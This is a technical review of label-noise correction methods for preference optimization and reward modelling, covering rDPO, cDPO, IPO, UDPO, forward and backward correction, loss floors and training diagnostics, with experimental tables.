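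Zhou and colleagues use the same equivalence in their unified analysis of reward modelling and DPO with linear models. They reduce both to estimating the weights of a logistic regression. For reward modelling, they guard against overoptimization with a confidence set, which contains the weights that are plausible given the data. They calculate each policy's advantage over a reference policy under the least favourable weights in the set, and choose the policy for which this advantage is largest. A policy therefore scores badly if its apparent advantage depends on poorly measured features.

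The two analyses also differ in how they treat labels that someone corrupts after the random flips. The SquareχPO analysis assumes that each label is corrupted independently, whereas the linear analysis allows for an adversary who inspects the data first. Under independent corruption, which is the weaker threat, the lasting error grows by only the square root of 1/(1 − 2ε), or 1.3 at ε = 0.2, instead of by 1/(1 − 2ε) itself.

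### Correcting noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

Backward correction is safer when the quantity it corrects is bounded. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, apply it to the reward itself. They consider tasks such as mathematics, where a response is right or wrong and an imperfect reward model returns 1 or 0. If the reward model accepts wrong responses at rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at rate ρ⁻, the corrected reward is

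r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

where r̃ is the reward model's output. With both rates at 0.2, an accepted response gets 1.33 and a rejected one gets −0.33. The average over errors is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one.

These are the same weights as in rDPO, but the policy can't increase them by becoming more confident. The reward for an accepted response stays at 1.33 however likely the response becomes, so the objective has an upper limit. The KL penalty then discourages further drift.

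The correction still adds variance. With both rates at 0.2, a single corrected reward has a standard deviation of 0.67 around the true one. This spread doesn't grow with the margin, unlike the variance of the rDPO loss. Training also generates new responses on every pass, so independent errors tend to average out, whereas a fixed dataset repeats the same flipped labels.

Ordinary GRPO cancels the correction because it subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, which removes any shift and any scale factor. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore use Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the average but doesn't divide. This still removes the shift by ρ⁺ but keeps the factor 1/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻). Their experiments used one pair of rates for all prompts, so the correction only multiplied the learning signal by a constant. Dividing β by that constant would have had nearly the same effect,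 since their optimizer, AdamW, largely ignores the overall scale of the gradient. The correction restores the balance between reward and penalty that the errors had disturbed.

For ordinary GRPO, they estimate the true rewards' variance by subtracting the variance due to errors, then divide by this estimate. (GRPO itself divides by the standard deviation.) The estimate is unstable with only five responses per prompt, as in their experiments. At the error rates of one of their reward models, 0.216 and 0.324, the estimate is −0.15 when the model accepts four of the five responses. Dividing by a negative number would reverse the update, so an implementation needs a positive lower limit on the estimate.

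They trained two small language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions. The table gives final accuracy with Dr. GRPO:

| Language model | Source of reward errors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Random flips, rates 0.2 and 0.3 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RLHFlow reward model | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath reward model | 70.9% | 73.2% |
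| Llama-3.2-1B | Random flips, rates 0.2 and 0.3 | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RLHFlow reward model | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath reward model | 52.5% | 59.2% |

Correction helped in every case. With error-free rewards, Qwen reached 74.3% and Llama 65.7%. The corrected Llama model beat its error-free baseline. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that correction acts as a regularizer, but the result could also be due to chance, since they used one fixed random seed.

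The method assumes that the reward model's errors are random given the prompt and whether the response is correct. If a reward model always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, the corrected reward for that answer is as high as for a right one, and training will make it more common. The error rates came from a held-out sample in which half the answers were deliberately corrupted, and a policy may learn to make mistakes that the reward model catches less often than the corrupted answers. In the code experiments, the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, and correction raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

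## Bounding and regularizing the corrected loss

On a small dataset, training can lower the backward-corrected loss long after the model has stopped improving. A developer can set a lower bound on the loss, correct for a lower flip rate, aim for a finite margin, or limit how far and how long the model trains, but each remedy brings back some bias.

### A floor at zero

The best-known remedy comes from positive-unlabelled learning, in which a classifier trains on some examples known to be positive and many with no label. Researchers estimate the loss on negative examples by subtracting the part due to positives from the loss on unlabelled examples. The true loss is never negative, but a flexible network can push the estimate below zero. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues therefore set negative estimates to zero in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017), and *Focused PU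 learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on their method.

*Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to two unlabelled sets with different, known shares of positives. This is the same problem as learning from flipped labels. If both classes are equally common and 20% of labels are flipped, the examples labelled positive form a set with 80% positives, and those labelled negative form a set with 20%. The estimator's weights are then 1.33 and −0.33, the same as in rDPO.

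One of their tests was to distinguish even handwritten digits from odd ones, with balanced classes and 200 passes through the data. The table gives a five-layer network's test accuracy, averaged over five runs. The "best pass" is the one with the highest test accuracy. A developer without clean test labels could not identify it exactly.

| Training loss | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
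|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, last pass | 80.6% | 70.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncorrected, best pass | 95.6% | 91.4% | 79.2% |
| Corrected, last pass | 78.0% | 64.7% | 53.3% |
| Corrected, best pass | 96.1% | 94.5% | 91.1% |
| Corrected with floor, last pass | 95.2% | 93.0% | 88.1% |
| Corrected with floor, best pass | 96.3% | 94.9% | 91.5% |

The floor hardly improves the best pass, but it makes training for too long much less damaging. Correction itself adds only half a point at 20% noise if training stops in time, but 12 points at 40%.

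Lu and colleagues also found that the test error tended to start rising when the corrected training loss fell below zero, across several datasets, networks and optimizers. A linear classifier barely overfitted, and at 40% noise its final accuracy was 87.2%, far above the deep network's 53.3%. These results show a correlation, and a lower bound on the loss does not always prevent overfitting. Han, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Pumpout*, cite earlier work in which networks overfitted badly on a corrected loss that went negative but had a lower bound.

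### Clipping pairs or batches

Lu and colleagues apply the floor to two averages, the estimated losses on positives and on negatives. In preference data, swapping the two responses turns one class into the other, so the floor applies to only one average, the mean corrected loss.

Clipping each pair's loss separately is easier to code, but it removes the negative losses that correctly labelled pairs are supposed to have. These balance the large positive losses on flipped pairs, and only the average has to stay above zero. At ε = 0.2, a pair's rDPO loss reaches zero at a margin of 0.97, and clipping then stops the pair from contributing to training. At ε = 0.4, this happens at a margin of only 0.28.

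Even unlimited data can't raise the margins above these values. Once the correctly labelled pairs have dropped out, only the flipped pairs affect the margin, and they lower it. At ε = 0.2, every preference shared by more than 73% of careful annotators gets the same margin, 0.97. Uncorrected DPO allows margins up to 1.39, so pair-by-pair clipping shrinks clear preferences more than no correction does. At ε = 0.4, the limits are 0.28 with clipping and 0.41 without correction.

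Clipping a batch average works better, but the result depends on the batch size. Some batches contain few flips by chance. Their average goes negative first, and clipping removes them, so the batches that remain contain more than their share of flips. If preferences are definite, ε = 0.2 and all pairs share one margin, the binomial distribution of flips gives these stopping points:

| Pairs averaged before clipping | Final margin | Predicted probability |
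|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 73% |
| 16 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 64 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 256 | 3.6 | 97% |

Developers who train large models often process a few pairs at a time and add up the gradients before each update. They should apply the floor to the whole batch by also adding up the losses and skipping the update if the total loss is negative.

### Reversing the gradient

Clipping stops learning from a batch whose average loss is negative. Taking the absolute value of the average reverses the gradient, so training raises the loss back toward zero. Lu and colleagues also tried reversing the gradient at an adjustable strength. With 40% of the digit labels flipped, adjustable reversal finished at 90.3% accuracy, clipping at 88.1% and the absolute value at 78.5%. Full reversal was therefore too strong at 40% noise, but at 20% all three methods finished at about 95%.

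*SIGUA* turns reversal into a general method. It uses gradient descent on good data and gradient ascent, at a reduced learning rate, on bad data. For backward correction, bad data are the examples with a negative corrected loss. In *Pumpout*, an earlier version of the paper, the procedure checks the sign of each example's corrected loss separately and multiplies the reversed gradient by a number between 0 and 1, which Han and colleagues choose on a validation set. They explain that reversal removes what the network has already memorized, whereas clipping only stops it from memorizing more.

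In rDPO, checking each pair separately would hold memorized margins near 0.97 at ε = 0.2, the same low ceiling as pair-by-pair clipping. The formula printed in *Pumpout* sums the corrected losses for all possible labels. With symmetric flips, this sum equals the sum of the ordinary losses, which is never negative, so the reversal would never happen. An implementation should use only the corrected loss for the recorded label.

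### Biased but consistent

For any fixed model, a floor can only raise the estimated loss, so the clipped estimate is too high on average. Lu and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows, so the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the clean risk. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) prove the same in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* for a related problem, in which annotators give the difference between two examples' probabilities of being positive.

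The proofs assume that the model's outputs are bounded and that its clean risk stays above some positive number. The size of that number matters a great deal. If ε = 0.2 and no margin exceeds 5, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the chance of a negative average over 4,000 pairs to no more than 1% for a model with a clean risk of 0.2. For a model with a clean risk of 0.02, the bound is 95%, which is too weak to be useful.

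Disagreement among careful annotators keeps the clean risk above zero. If 90% of them prefer the same response on every pair, no model can have a clean risk below 0.33, so a floor at zero is lower than necessary. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* describes an earlier method that can reverse the gradient below a threshold other than zero. A developer who has measured how often careful annotators agree could set this threshold to the minimum clean risk for that agreement rate. Setting it too high would stop the model from learning clear preferences.

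### Unbiased losses with noisy gradients

*Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* argues that putting a floor on the loss doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is the variance of the gradient. An unbiased loss has an unbiased gradient, but that gradient can vary so much that most training steps go in a poor direction.

Its experiments used complementary labels, each of which names one class that an image does not belong to. With ten classes, the corrected loss gives the named class a weight of −8 and every other class a weight of 1, a far more extreme correction than rDPO's 1.33 and −0.33. The corrected loss fell far below zero when each image kept the same label throughout training, but it fluctuated without staying negative when the researchers drew a new label for each image on every pass. Because the loss formula was the same in both cases, they attributed the overfitting to having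 only one fixed label per example, a limitation that most preference datasets share.

The researchers then trained a network on correct labels and compared its gradients with those that other losses would have given. These are their averages for one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, along with the accuracy each loss reached in a separate training run:

| Loss | Squared bias of gradient | Variance of gradient | Test accuracy |
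|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.000007 | 0.10 | 29% |
| Unbiased, clipped at zero | 0.022 | 0.07 | 34% |
| Unbiased, reversed gradient | 13 | 38 | 41% |
| Forward correction | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 55% |

Clipping reduced the variance by only about 30%. Forward correction, which adjusts the model's prediction instead of the loss, had roughly 9,000 times less variance than the unbiased loss but introduced a small bias. Gradient error can't fully explain the results, however, because gradient reversal had by far the noisiest gradients and still performed better than clipping.

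### Correcting for fewer flips

A simpler way to reduce variance is to correct less, either by setting ε̂ below the estimated flip rate or, equivalently, by mixing the noise matrix with the identity, as Patrini and colleagues suggest. The table shows the effect when the true rate is 0.2 and preferences are definite. The last column is for 100 labels on comparisons to which the model must give the same score.

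| Assumed rate ε̂ | Standard deviation of the slope | Best margin with unlimited data | Chance that the loss has no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.39 | below 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.95 | 0.6% |
| 0.15 | 0.57 | 2.56 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | no limit | 56% |

Lowering ε̂ from 0.2 to 0.15 removes most of the risk that the loss has no minimum and still allows predicted probabilities of up to 93%. Lowering it to 0.1 removes almost all of the risk, but limits predicted probabilities to 87.5%.

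Lowering ε̂ doesn't protect a model that can memorize individual pairs. The loss on those pairs has no minimum for any positive ε̂, so a smaller value only slows the growth of their margins. If each step changes the margin by 0.1 times the slope of the loss, a memorized pair reaches a margin of about 15 after 1,000 steps with ε̂ = 0.1, compared with about 35 with ε̂ = 0.2.

### Smoothing in the other direction

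Conservative DPO, or cDPO, smooths the labels, so it penalizes large margins where rDPO rewards them. Its loss on a pair is

log(1 + e^(−z)) + ε·z

This loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 at ε = 0.2. The margin of a memorized pair stops growing at that value, whether the pair's label is right or wrong.

Label smoothing in cDPO regularizes the loss but doesn't undo the effect of flips. Flipped labels already shrink the learned margins, and smoothing shrinks them further. With ε = 0.2, cDPO learns the same margins as uncorrected training would at a flip rate of 32%. With many labels per comparison, the largest margin, reached when the preference is definite, falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

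Wei and colleagues work out when to smooth and when to do the opposite. A smoothing rate r gives the recorded label a weight of 1 − r/2 and the opposite label r/2, so a negative r corresponds to backward correction. Let r* be the rate that would work best on clean labels. With symmetric flips, their result for the best rate on noisy labels can be written as

(1 − r)(1 − 2ε) = 1 − r*

Random flips act like label smoothing, so the developer only needs to adjust for the difference between the smoothing they already provide and the amount that is best. If the best smoothing rate for clean labels is r* = 0.4, it drops to 0.25 when 10% of the labels are flipped. At 20% it is zero, so ordinary DPO is the right choice. At 30% it is −0.5, which is backward correction with ε̂ = 0.17, well below the true flip rate. Backward correction with the true flip rate is right only if r* is zero.

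A model that can memorize a few thousand pairs would probably benefit from some smoothing even if no labels were flipped, which is another reason to correct less. The formula averages over all possible flips, so it leaves out the extra variance that a negative smoothing rate adds on a small dataset.

The experiments by Wei and colleagues broadly agree with the formula. For CIFAR-10, the noise rate is the share of images labeled with a random wrong class.

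| Dataset and noise | r = 0.8 | r = 0 | Strongest negative rate tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice, clean | 98.0% | 97.6% | 94.3% |
| Splice, 40% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 88.9% | 85.1% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 73.2% | 75.3% | 77.4% |

On CIFAR-10 with moderate noise, positive and negative label smoothing improved accuracy by about the same amount. Negative smoothing was better only when noise was heavy. Accuracy doesn't show whether the margins were too large.

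On CIFAR-10, training with a negative rate from the start often gave poor results, so Wei and colleagues also tried starting with the ordinary loss and switching later, and reported whichever result was better. Networks tend to learn from clean examples first, and the negative rate then makes them more confident in what they have learned. A developer could begin with DPO and switch to rDPO in the same way. But on a few thousand pairs, the switch might come just as the model begins to memorize labels, when rDPO's lack of a minimum does the most harm.

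### A finite target

Identity preference optimization (IPO), another variant of DPO, gives every pair a finite target. It replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which in terms of the margin is proportional to

(z − ½)²

The IPO loss is lowest at a margin of ½ and rises if the margin grows further. With β = 0.1, the two log-probability ratios differ by 5 at that minimum. If 10% of the labels for a comparison disagree with the rest, the margin that minimizes the expected loss is 0.40 for IPO and 2.20 for DPO.

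Flips also do simpler damage under IPO, where they shrink every optimal margin by the same factor. If a share p of careful annotators prefer a response, its optimal margin is p − ½ on clean labels and (1 − 2ε)(p − ½) when labels are flipped at rate ε. Provided the model can fit each comparison separately, multiplying β by 1 − 2ε therefore restores the correct log-probability ratios for all of them, which no single change to β can do for DPO.

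The squared loss gives heavy weight to pairs whose labels contradict the model. Its slope is five times as large at a margin of −2 as at zero, compared with 1.8 times for the DPO loss. A flipped label on a clear preference can therefore have a strong influence, though IPO's small target keeps most margins from reaching that size.

### Weight decay, β and early stopping

Lu and colleagues tried two general-purpose regularizers, weight decay, which pulls a network's weights toward zero, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Stronger settings of either reduced the overfitting somewhat but did not stop it.

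The usual weight decay has even less effect when developers fine-tune a language model. With a learning rate of one millionth and a decay setting of 0.01, decay shrinks the weights by 0.001% over 1,000 steps. It also pulls the weights toward zero rather than toward the reference model, unless the developer trains only a small set of added weights that start with no effect.

Raising β normally keeps a DPO model closer to its reference model, but this works only if the loss has a minimum. If the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.4, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the required difference in log-probability ratios from 24 to 12. Without a minimum, there is no such margin, and the slope of the rDPO loss with respect to the difference in log-probability ratios approaches c·β. Under plain gradient descent, a larger β therefore pushes the model away from the reference faster.

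Stopping early is more dependable. With 4,000 pairs and batches of 16, one pass takes 250 steps, so a developer can save checkpoints every 50 steps and compare them. The digit experiment suggests that a well-timed stop helps about as much as a floor, and that the two work well together because a floor makes the timing less critical.

### Warning signs to log

The mean corrected loss over a whole pass should stay above zero, because the clean risk is positive. A single batch is too noisy to check this. If a model prefers the correct response by a margin of 5 on every pair and ε = 0.2, about 60% of its 16-pair batches have a negative average. The standard error of the mean over 4,000 pairs is 0.05, so an average below −0.1 means the model is fitting flipped labels or ε̂ is too high.

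Training disagreement, the share of training pairs on which the model's prediction differs from the recorded label, often gives an earlier warning. If 20% of labels are flipped, a model that has learned the true preferences will disagree with about 20% of the labels, and a less accurate model will disagree with more. Disagreement below the estimated flip rate ε̂ suggests memorization. A model that has memorized every label with a margin of 0.5 has zero disagreement, but its mean corrected loss is 0.31, which looks normal. With 4,000 pairs, the standard error of the disagreement is about 0.6 percentage points, so a fall to 18% is noticeable, although the uncertainty in ε̂ is usually larger.

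If margins on held-out pairs keep rising while accuracy stays flat, the model is becoming more confident without improving at picking the better response. Logging a high percentile of the margins as well as the average helps, since runaway margins may affect only some kinds of pair. If careful annotators agree on only 95% of the clearest comparisons, no margin above 2.9 is justified.

The corrected loss on held-out pairs can help choose the checkpoint, because the model has not adapted to those labels. Differences in this loss between checkpoints are less noisy than the losses themselves, since the same flips affect both. If margins rise from 2 to 2.5 between two checkpoints, flips in 500 held-out pairs add a standard error of about 0.015 to the difference, compared with 0.06 for the loss at the first checkpoint. But if ε̂ is too high, the held-out loss also rewards large margins and may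 never turn upward. A developer who is unsure of the noise rate should therefore calculate the held-out loss with a lower ε̂, or use the ordinary loss on carefully relabelled pairs.

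## Correcting the prediction instead of the loss

The remedies for backward correction all restrain a loss that otherwise has no lower bound. Forward correction instead builds the flip rate into the model's prediction and leaves the loss function unchanged, so the loss is bounded above and below. A model trained this way can still memorize flipped labels, even when the developer knows the exact flip rate.

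### Predicting the recorded label

A model that gives the response labelled better a margin of z predicts that careful annotators would prefer that response with probability σ(z). The record can favour the response for two reasons: annotators prefer it and the label is correct, or they prefer the other one and the label is flipped. The model's predicted probability for the recorded label is therefore

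P(z) = (1 − ε)·σ(z) + ε·σ(−z)

and the forward-corrected loss is −log P(z). For any number of classes, Patrini and colleagues multiply the predicted probabilities by the transposed noise matrix, so they never have to invert it.

P(z) always lies between ε and 1 − ε, so the loss lies between −log(1 − ε) and −log ε, or 0.22 and 1.61 at ε = 0.2. At a margin of −20, a flipped label has a loss of 20 under DPO but only 1.61 with the corrected prediction.

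The slope follows from Bayes' rule. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that, for a preference pair, gives the slope's size as the probability that the label is correct, after seeing it, minus σ(z). DPO in effect treats every label as certainly correct, which sets the first term to 1. At z = 0 and ε = 0.2, the label raises the model's probability from 50% to 80%, so the slope is 0.30. At z = −5 and the same ε, the label raises it only from 0.7% to 2.6%, so the slope is 0.02.

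| Margin toward the recorded label | Forward loss | Forward slope | DPO slope | rDPO slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.59 | 0.020 | 0.993 | 1.327 |
| −2 | 1.30 | 0.232 | 0.881 | 1.214 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.086 | 0.119 | 0.453 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.340 |

Wang and colleagues calculate that the slope is steepest at z = ½·log(ε/(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.2 this is a margin of −0.69, where the slope is 0.33. To the left of that point the curve flattens toward its upper limit, so the loss is not convex, and gradient descent can end at different points depending on where it starts. The proof that backward correction leaves the curvature unchanged doesn't apply to this loss.

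In return, label flips add far less variance to forward correction than to rDPO. At a true margin of 5, the standard deviation they add to the slope is 0.01 for forward correction and 0.67 for rDPO. Forward correction is also the "most efficient method" in the earlier one-weight example, where its standard error was less than half that of backward correction.

### What the theorem preserves

A loss is proper if its average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. The logistic loss is proper. Patrini and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, for a proper loss, the same model minimizes the forward-corrected loss on noisy labels and the original loss on clean labels.

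The proof for preference pairs is short. If careful annotators prefer response A with probability p, then A is the recorded preference with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The loss is lowest when P = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z) equals that probability, which happens when σ(z) = p.

As Patrini and colleagues note, this property is weaker than unbiasedness. Backward correction makes the average loss equal the clean loss for every model, whereas forward correction guarantees only that the same model minimizes both. When preferences are certain and ε = 0.2, a model with a true margin of 1.5 on every pair has an average forward loss of 0.53 and a clean loss of 0.20. At a margin of 5, the two losses are 0.50 and 0.007. A developer can tell from the forward loss which of the two models is better, but not by how much.

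The theorem also holds only if the model is flexible enough to give every pair its correct margin. Suppose a reward depends only on length, through a single weight, and 90% of careful annotators prefer the longer response, whether it is longer by one unit or by five. The correct margin is 2.2 in both cases, but the model has to make one margin five times the other. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair and unlimited clean labels, DPO gives margins of 0.59 and 2.97, and so does backward correction on noisy labels. Forward correction at ε = 0.2 gives 2.2 and 11. It fits the first kind of pair and almost ignores the annotators who prefer the shorter response in the second, because the slope of the loss is close to zero there. This model ranks every pair correctly, but its clean risk is 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.69 of a model with no preferences.

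### Two meanings of "unbiased"

The papers on preference noise use "unbiased" in conflicting ways. Before introducing rDPO, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues present the forward-corrected loss as the maximum-likelihood loss for noisy preferences, but reject it because it is biased. They mean that its average over label flips differs from the DPO loss on the clean label. rDPO is unbiased in this sense, which is the usual statistical one.

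Wang and colleagues call their own loss unbiased direct preference optimization, or UDPO. They start from the model that ordinary DPO would learn on noisy labels, work out how its margins relate to those of a model trained on true preferences, and substitute this relation into the DPO loss. The result is

−log[(e^z + a)/(e^z + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε)

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − ε gives P(z). UDPO is therefore forward correction minus a constant, log(1 + a), which they drop in their appendix because it doesn't affect the gradient. They use "unbiased" to mean that the best model under the loss is the one that clean labels would have produced, which is the property in Patrini and colleagues' second theorem. Their reward-model version, URM, has the same form.

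One paper calls the forward loss biased and another calls it unbiased, and both are right by their own definitions. Wei and colleagues cite the second theorem as proof that the forward loss equals the clean loss on average, but that result is not in the theorem.

The dropped constant matters when a developer compares values of ε̂. At a margin of zero, the forward loss is 0.69 whatever the assumed rate, but the UDPO loss is 0.69 at ε̂ = 0, 0.47 at 0.2 and 0.18 at 0.4. A search for the lowest validation loss would therefore favour large values of ε̂ merely because the constant is missing. Adding log(1 + a) back makes the comparison fair.

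Ray Chowdhury and colleagues obtain conservative DPO (cDPO) from the forward loss by replacing the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, which gives an upper bound. The two losses differ most at large margins. At z = 5 and ε = 0.2, cDPO is 1.01 and rising with the margin, whereas the forward loss is 0.23 and still falling.

### When the assumed rate is too high

Wang and colleagues say that overestimating the flip rate does no harm, which they call downward compatibility. The summary on the paper's conference page presents this as a practical advantage because developers rarely know the true rate. The proof shows that if ε̂ is at least ε, the average loss keeps falling as the true margin grows, so the best margin is infinite.

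An infinite margin is correct only because the paper assumes that true preferences are certain, with every careful annotator choosing the same response. A higher ε̂ then can't push the target any further. If some careful annotators would disagree, the best prediction is (q − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂), as under backward correction, where q is the share of recorded labels favouring the response. The paper's proof that the loss ranks responses correctly contains an equivalent formula. For a response that 80% of careful annotators prefer, it gives these predictions:

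| Assumed rate ε̂ | No labels flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.2 | no finite margin | 80% |
| 0.3 | no finite margin | 95% |
| 0.4 | no finite margin | no finite margin |

When 20% of labels are flipped but the correction assumes 30%, it turns true odds of 4 to 1 into odds of 19 to 1. On clean data, an assumed flip rate of ε̂ = 0.2 is enough to turn an 80% preference into a certainty.

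When no finite margin minimizes the loss, backward correction inflates the margin much more than forward correction does. On the clean data with ε̂ = 0.3, if each training step changes the margin by 0.1 times the slope of the average loss, the margin after 10,000 steps is about 5 under forward correction and about 250 under backward correction. Overestimating the noise rate is therefore much safer with UDPO than with rDPO, but it still distorts the strength of the model's preferences.

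Ranking tests can't detect this distortion, since the margin keeps its correct sign. Wang and colleagues judge their reward models by picking the best of 20 responses, which depends only on ranking. They also simulate a single comparison with flip rates of 20% and 40%. A loss that assumes a 40% flip rate recovers the right answer in both cases, but the true preference in that simulation is certain.

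They extend the claim to flip rates that vary between pairs, and recommend a single ε̂ for all pairs, at least as high as the highest rate. In the earlier example, 90% of careful annotators agree on every pair, half the pairs have no flips, and the other half have a 40% flip rate. Setting ε̂ = 0.4 gives the correct 90% for the noisy half but pushes the margins on the clean half toward infinity.

Underestimating the rate leaves the margins too small, just as it does under backward correction.

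### The early experiments

Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on images and film reviews in 2016, before anyone applied them to preference pairs. These are the test accuracies when the corrections used the true error rates. The digit and review results are averages of five runs, and the CIFAR results come from single runs.

| Data and wrong labels | Uncorrected | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
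| Digits, 60% of some classes | 53.0% | 93.0% | 97.3% |
| Reviews, 40% of one class, small network | 58.1% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| Reviews, 40% of one class, recurrent network | 71.4% | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% spread evenly | 86.6% | 83.0% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% of some classes | 53.6% | 74.3% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% spread evenly | 57.9% | 55.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% of every class | 17.1% | 36.8% | 68.4% |

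The most striking result is in the last row, where forward correction almost matches the 68.5% that ordinary training reached on clean labels, but it is weak evidence about preference data. In that test, 60% of each class was labeled as one similar class, so the most common label was wrong, and a network that learned the recorded labels perfectly would have predicted the wrong class. The noise matrix contains the information needed to undo the swap. With symmetric flips below one half, the most common label for a pair is already right, so correction has much less to repair. The rows with evenly spread noise are a closer match, and there forward correction gains one point on CIFAR-10 and six on CIFAR-100. The reviews have two classes, as preference pairs do, and on them the two corrections perform about equally well.

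Patrini and colleagues believed that the advantage of forward correction was "not statistical", since both methods find the best model given infinite data. They attributed it to matrix inversion or harder optimization, but inversion is unlikely to be the cause. In the CIFAR-100 test with 60% noise, mislabeled examples from each class receive only the label of the next class in its group of five related classes, and no entry of the inverse matrix is larger than about 1.5.

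Later explanations of backward correction's problems are mostly statistical. A guarantee for infinite data doesn't cover 500 images per class. With so few examples, backward correction suffers from noisy gradients and from the negative losses that *SIGUA* describes. Patrini and colleagues were also partly right that optimization is a problem, because noisy gradients make a loss hard to minimize.

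### Flips that the model memorizes

Feng and colleagues tested whether forward correction falls short in practice only because developers don't know the true error rates. They gave the method the exact noise matrix on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and trained for a long time. Accuracy rose above that of uncorrected training, peaked early, and then fell to the same level as uncorrected training.

They explain the fall by considering a network that can fit each example separately, when each example has a single label. For a preference pair with ε below one half, −log P(z) keeps falling as z grows, so the best margin is infinite and favors the recorded label, whether or not that label is correct. If 20% of labels are flipped, a model that has memorized them all is right on 80% of its training pairs, as under DPO, and is fully confident in every recorded label. These assumptions fit a small alignment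 dataset with one label per pair well.

Wang and colleagues argue that the fading slope keeps the model from fitting flipped labels. Feng and colleagues call this softening an illusion because it changes the path of training but not its endpoint. Both are partly right, because the outcome depends on when training stops. DPO starts with a margin of zero on every pair, where the slope is close to its maximum for both correct and flipped labels. The slope fades on a flipped pair only if training on other pairs has already led the model to disagree with that label. This happens early for a common preference, such as liking answers that address the question, but may never happen for a preference that appears in only a few pairs.

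Once a label is memorized, forward correction at least does no more damage than DPO. If each step changes the margin by 0.1 times the slope of the loss, a memorized pair reaches a margin of 4.3 after 1,000 steps with forward correction, 4.6 with DPO and about 35 with rDPO.

More labels per example help because the model gains less from memorizing any one of them. When Feng and colleagues raised the number of labels from one to ten on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of noise correction rose steadily and approached that of training on perfectly selected clean examples.

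They also tried limiting what the network could learn. One version trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen, pretrained network, and another trained the whole network. Both used mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. With 50% of CIFAR-10 labels replaced, forward correction alone reached 79.8% accuracy, the frozen version 87.3% and the fully trained version 88.8%. Mixup without any correction reached 87.1%, so correction may have contributed little to these results. At 90% noise, the frozen version did far better than mixup alone, with 82.5% against 52.2%. On a million clothing photographs with real labeling errors, however, freezing lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 61.9%.

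The equivalent for a reward model is to train only the last layer. This removes much of the capacity to memorize, but not always enough, because a layer with 4,096 inputs can usually fit any set of labels on 4,000 pairs.

### Correct labels that have no effect

The slope also shrinks when the label is right and the model is wrong. Raising the margin on a correctly labelled pair from −5 to zero takes about 590 steps under forward correction and 60 under DPO, again with steps of 0.1 times the slope. Raising it from −10 to zero takes about 74,000 steps under forward correction and 110 under DPO.

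DPO doesn't begin in this position because it starts from zero margins. The risk is greater for a developer who continues training an existing reward model, or who trains with the ordinary loss first and then switches to forward correction. If the model learned in the first stage that longer answers are better, it may have large negative margins on the pairs that would correct this mistake. Some of the pairs with the most negative margins are worth relabelling before the switch. If most of their original labels turn out to be correct, forward correction would ignore the most useful data in the set.

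### A floor for the training loss

Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, derive a limit that shows when a model has started to fit flips. Nobody can predict random flips, so no model can have an average loss on fresh noisy labels below the entropy of those labels. With certain preferences and a constant flip rate, the entropy is

H = −(1 − ε)·log(1 − ε) − ε·log ε

At ε = 0.2 this is 0.50. A model that has learned every true preference has a forward loss of 0.22 on the correct labels and 1.61 on the flipped ones, and 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50. Memorizing the labels lowers the loss to 0.22 on all of them, so if the mean training loss falls clearly below 0.50, the model must be fitting flipped labels.

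| Flip rate ε | Lowest loss without seeing the labels | Lowest loss by memorizing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The first limit also holds for the ordinary DPO loss, which memorizing can reduce to zero. For UDPO, the developer has to subtract the missing constant, which lowers the limit at ε = 0.2 from 0.50 to 0.28.

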